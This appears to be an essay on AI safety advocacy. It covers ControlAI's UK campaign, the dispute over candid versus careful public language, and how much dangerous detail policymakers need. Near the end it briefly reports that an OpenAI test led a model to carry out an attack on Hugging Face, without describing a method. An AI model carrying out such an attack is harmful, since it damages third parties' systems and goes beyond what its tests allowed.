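Signing a statement can lead politicians to change policy, but it doesn't itself change policy. In March 2026 a cross-party group of MPs proposed an amendment, drafted with ControlAI's help, that would let the government shut down data centres or AI systems in an emergency. At least two of its 11 co-sponsors had signed the statement. This is the closest thing to lasting influence in the campaign's record, because these politicians acted again after signing. But Parliament had not considered the amendment by early May.

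Out-Law News' *Lawmakers seek ban on ‘superintelligent’ AI* describes a separate bill to prevent the development of superintelligence, which ControlAI drafted and the Labour MP Alex Sobel introduced. Bills introduced this way very rarely become law. Digital Watch's *UK lawmakers push for binding rules on advanced AI* reports that the government had already assured MPs that existing rules were sufficient.

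lgonza compared ControlAI with eight other British campaigns and found its recruitment of lawmakers among the fastest. The post discloses a conflict of interest, as its two authors belong to a group that works with ControlAI. One of their own comparisons shows how far ControlAI still has to go. Friends of the Earth's Big Ask campaign, launched in 2005, led to the Climate Change Act three and a half years later. It had the signatures of 412 MPs, or 64% of the House of Commons, and about 200,000 people had written to their MPs. ControlAI's signatories in the Commons come to about 7% of MPs.

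The campaign also reached few of the people who decide government policy. Between late 2024 and the end of 2025, AI companies and their supporters had at least 530 recorded meetings with ministers about AI, while ControlAI had about one. ControlAI's success with ordinary lawmakers is therefore a poor guide to whether candour works on ministers. The gap in meetings doesn't show that ministers avoided ControlAI because it was blunt, since the companies have far more money and staff.

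### Careful language and continued access

The dispute over how frankly to speak had begun in 2023, when Connor Leahy and Gabriel Alfour published *Lying is Cowardice, not Strategy*. Leahy, who as a student had decided not to release his copy of GPT-2, by then ran the AI company Conjecture. He and Alfour complained that many AI safety advocates privately wanted all progress towards human-level AI to stop but publicly backed milder policies to be taken seriously. They called this lying because it predictably leaves others with false beliefs.

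They also thought staying quiet hurt anyone who did speak frankly. Suppose eight of a minister's ten advisers privately want a halt, but only two say so. The minister reasonably concludes that those two hold a fringe view. If all eight spoke, a halt would look like the mainstream position. Each adviser who stays quiet to protect their access makes it riskier for the others to be honest. In a follow-up, *On Lies and Liars*, Alfour argued that being candid in private doesn't solve the problem, because it doesn't make people's true opinions common knowledge.

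Several critics objected to the word "lying". One pointed out that someone who wants a minimum wage of $20 an hour can honestly campaign for $15 if that is more likely to pass, as long as they don't hide their preference for $20. The AI safety researcher Paul Christiano, whom the post had singled out, denied hiding his views. He said he often pointed out that building AI later and more slowly would be safer, but expected such a slowdown to be costly and to need clearer evidence of danger. Another commenter thought well-designed safety rules enforced by a regulator could reduce the risk below 5%, and someone who believes this can honestly make a mild proposal.

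The critics are right that supporting a compromise isn't dishonest in itself, but Leahy and Alfour have a stronger case when listeners can't tell that it is a compromise. At a Senate hearing, a senator asked how concerned to be about apocalyptic risks from AI, and Jason Matheny, the head of the RAND Corporation, answered that he didn't know. One commenter thought the answer misrepresented Matheny's probable views, another thought he was uncertain only about timing, and a third thought he had avoided the question. If people who knew the field couldn't agree on what he meant, the senators were unlikely to work it out.

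There is less evidence for the argument that careful speakers keep their access and so achieve more. In *Integrity in AI Governance and Advocacy*, a participant who had once made complaints like Leahy and Alfour's said that moving to Washington had made them more sympathetic to people working with the government. This suggests that the pressure to be careful is real, but not that giving in to it leads to better policy.

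A 2026 survey offers some indirect support for careful language. Mauro (2026) introduces the results in *What 111 National Security Practitioners and Policymakers Actually Think About Artificial Intelligence*, and IST's *Safety Takes a Back Seat* reports that 72% of respondents put hostile misuse of AI, such as the creation of biological or cyber weapons, among their top three concerns. An adviser who talks about AI-assisted bioweapons is therefore starting from a concern many officials already have. But the survey didn't test whether any argument changed respondents' minds.

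*Safety researchers should take a public stance* (2025) argues that employees of AI companies who would prefer a ban on human-level AI to the current race should say so publicly. An employee might lose their job for calling for a ban, so their statement would be stronger evidence of a sincere belief in the danger than the same statement from a campaigner, who gains standing among allies by making it.

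### How much dangerous detail a policymaker needs

A researcher can say, "I think this could kill everyone, and I won't describe the method." The listener may doubt the claim but knows what the researcher believes. An adviser who believes the same thing but talks only about annual reports leaves the listener mistaken about the adviser's opinion. Fear of an information hazard can justify keeping the method secret, but it seldom justifies hiding the conclusion, because anyone can already buy a book that argues for it.

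Most policymakers seem to lack basic facts about AI rather than secret ones. García Martínez notes that British parliamentarians typically have two to five staff and little time for technical papers. She quotes an American campaigner who, in December 2024, met at least five congressional offices that were surprised to hear existing whistleblower laws didn't cover AI developers. *Lawmakers gathered quietly to talk about AI* (2026), from Rep. Min's office, describes a discussion in Congress where members' worries included federal workers giving sensitive data to chatbots and AI systems making pornographic images of real people. An expert could explain all of this without revealing dangerous secrets.

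Safety and persuasion therefore conflict in fewer cases than the argument between jbash and Pace might suggest. A researcher who wants a lawmaker to support general regulation can usually give the full reasons. The developer jbash describes is a harder case, because its engineers may need the technical details.

### When the evidence is itself dangerous

Some warnings depend on showing that a particular model can do something harmful. If officials doubt that a model can design a dangerous pathogen, the most convincing evidence is a working design, which nobody should publish. General arguments about AI won't settle their doubt, because they may accept all of them and still doubt that this model can do it.

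But if a biologist with the right clearance can check the design and report whether it would work, a lawmaker, like the minister who couldn't follow the technical reasons anyway, loses little by not seeing it. The lawmaker still depends on whoever chose the biologist.

After an incident, politicians may demand details whether or not a researcher wants to share them. IAPP's *Autonomous cyberattacks fuel US Congress' AI focus through 2026 midterms and beyond* reports that Senator Josh Hawley sent OpenAI 16 questions in September 2026, after one of the company's tests set off an attack on Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. Hawley wanted to know how the attack happened and how OpenAI responded. OpenAI could say when it noticed the problem and what it did next without teaching anyone to repeat the attack, but a full account of how its model carried out the attack could be more dangerous.

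Lawmakers face a similar difficulty, because a law that bans one dangerous training method has to describe it, which shows everyone what to try. A law that halts all advanced AI development doesn't reveal the method, but it causes much larger losses. By the earlier rule of thumb, a lawmaker needs to think the danger only 1% likely to support a ban whose losses would be a hundredth of the harm it prevents, but 25% likely to support a general halt whose losses would be a quarter of that harm. A researcher who keeps the method secret may therefore have to ask for a general halt, which requires much stronger evidence.

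A government could instead let a regulator confidentially order particular companies to stop using the method. This would keep the secret and limit the losses, but only if the regulator knew every company that might try the method.
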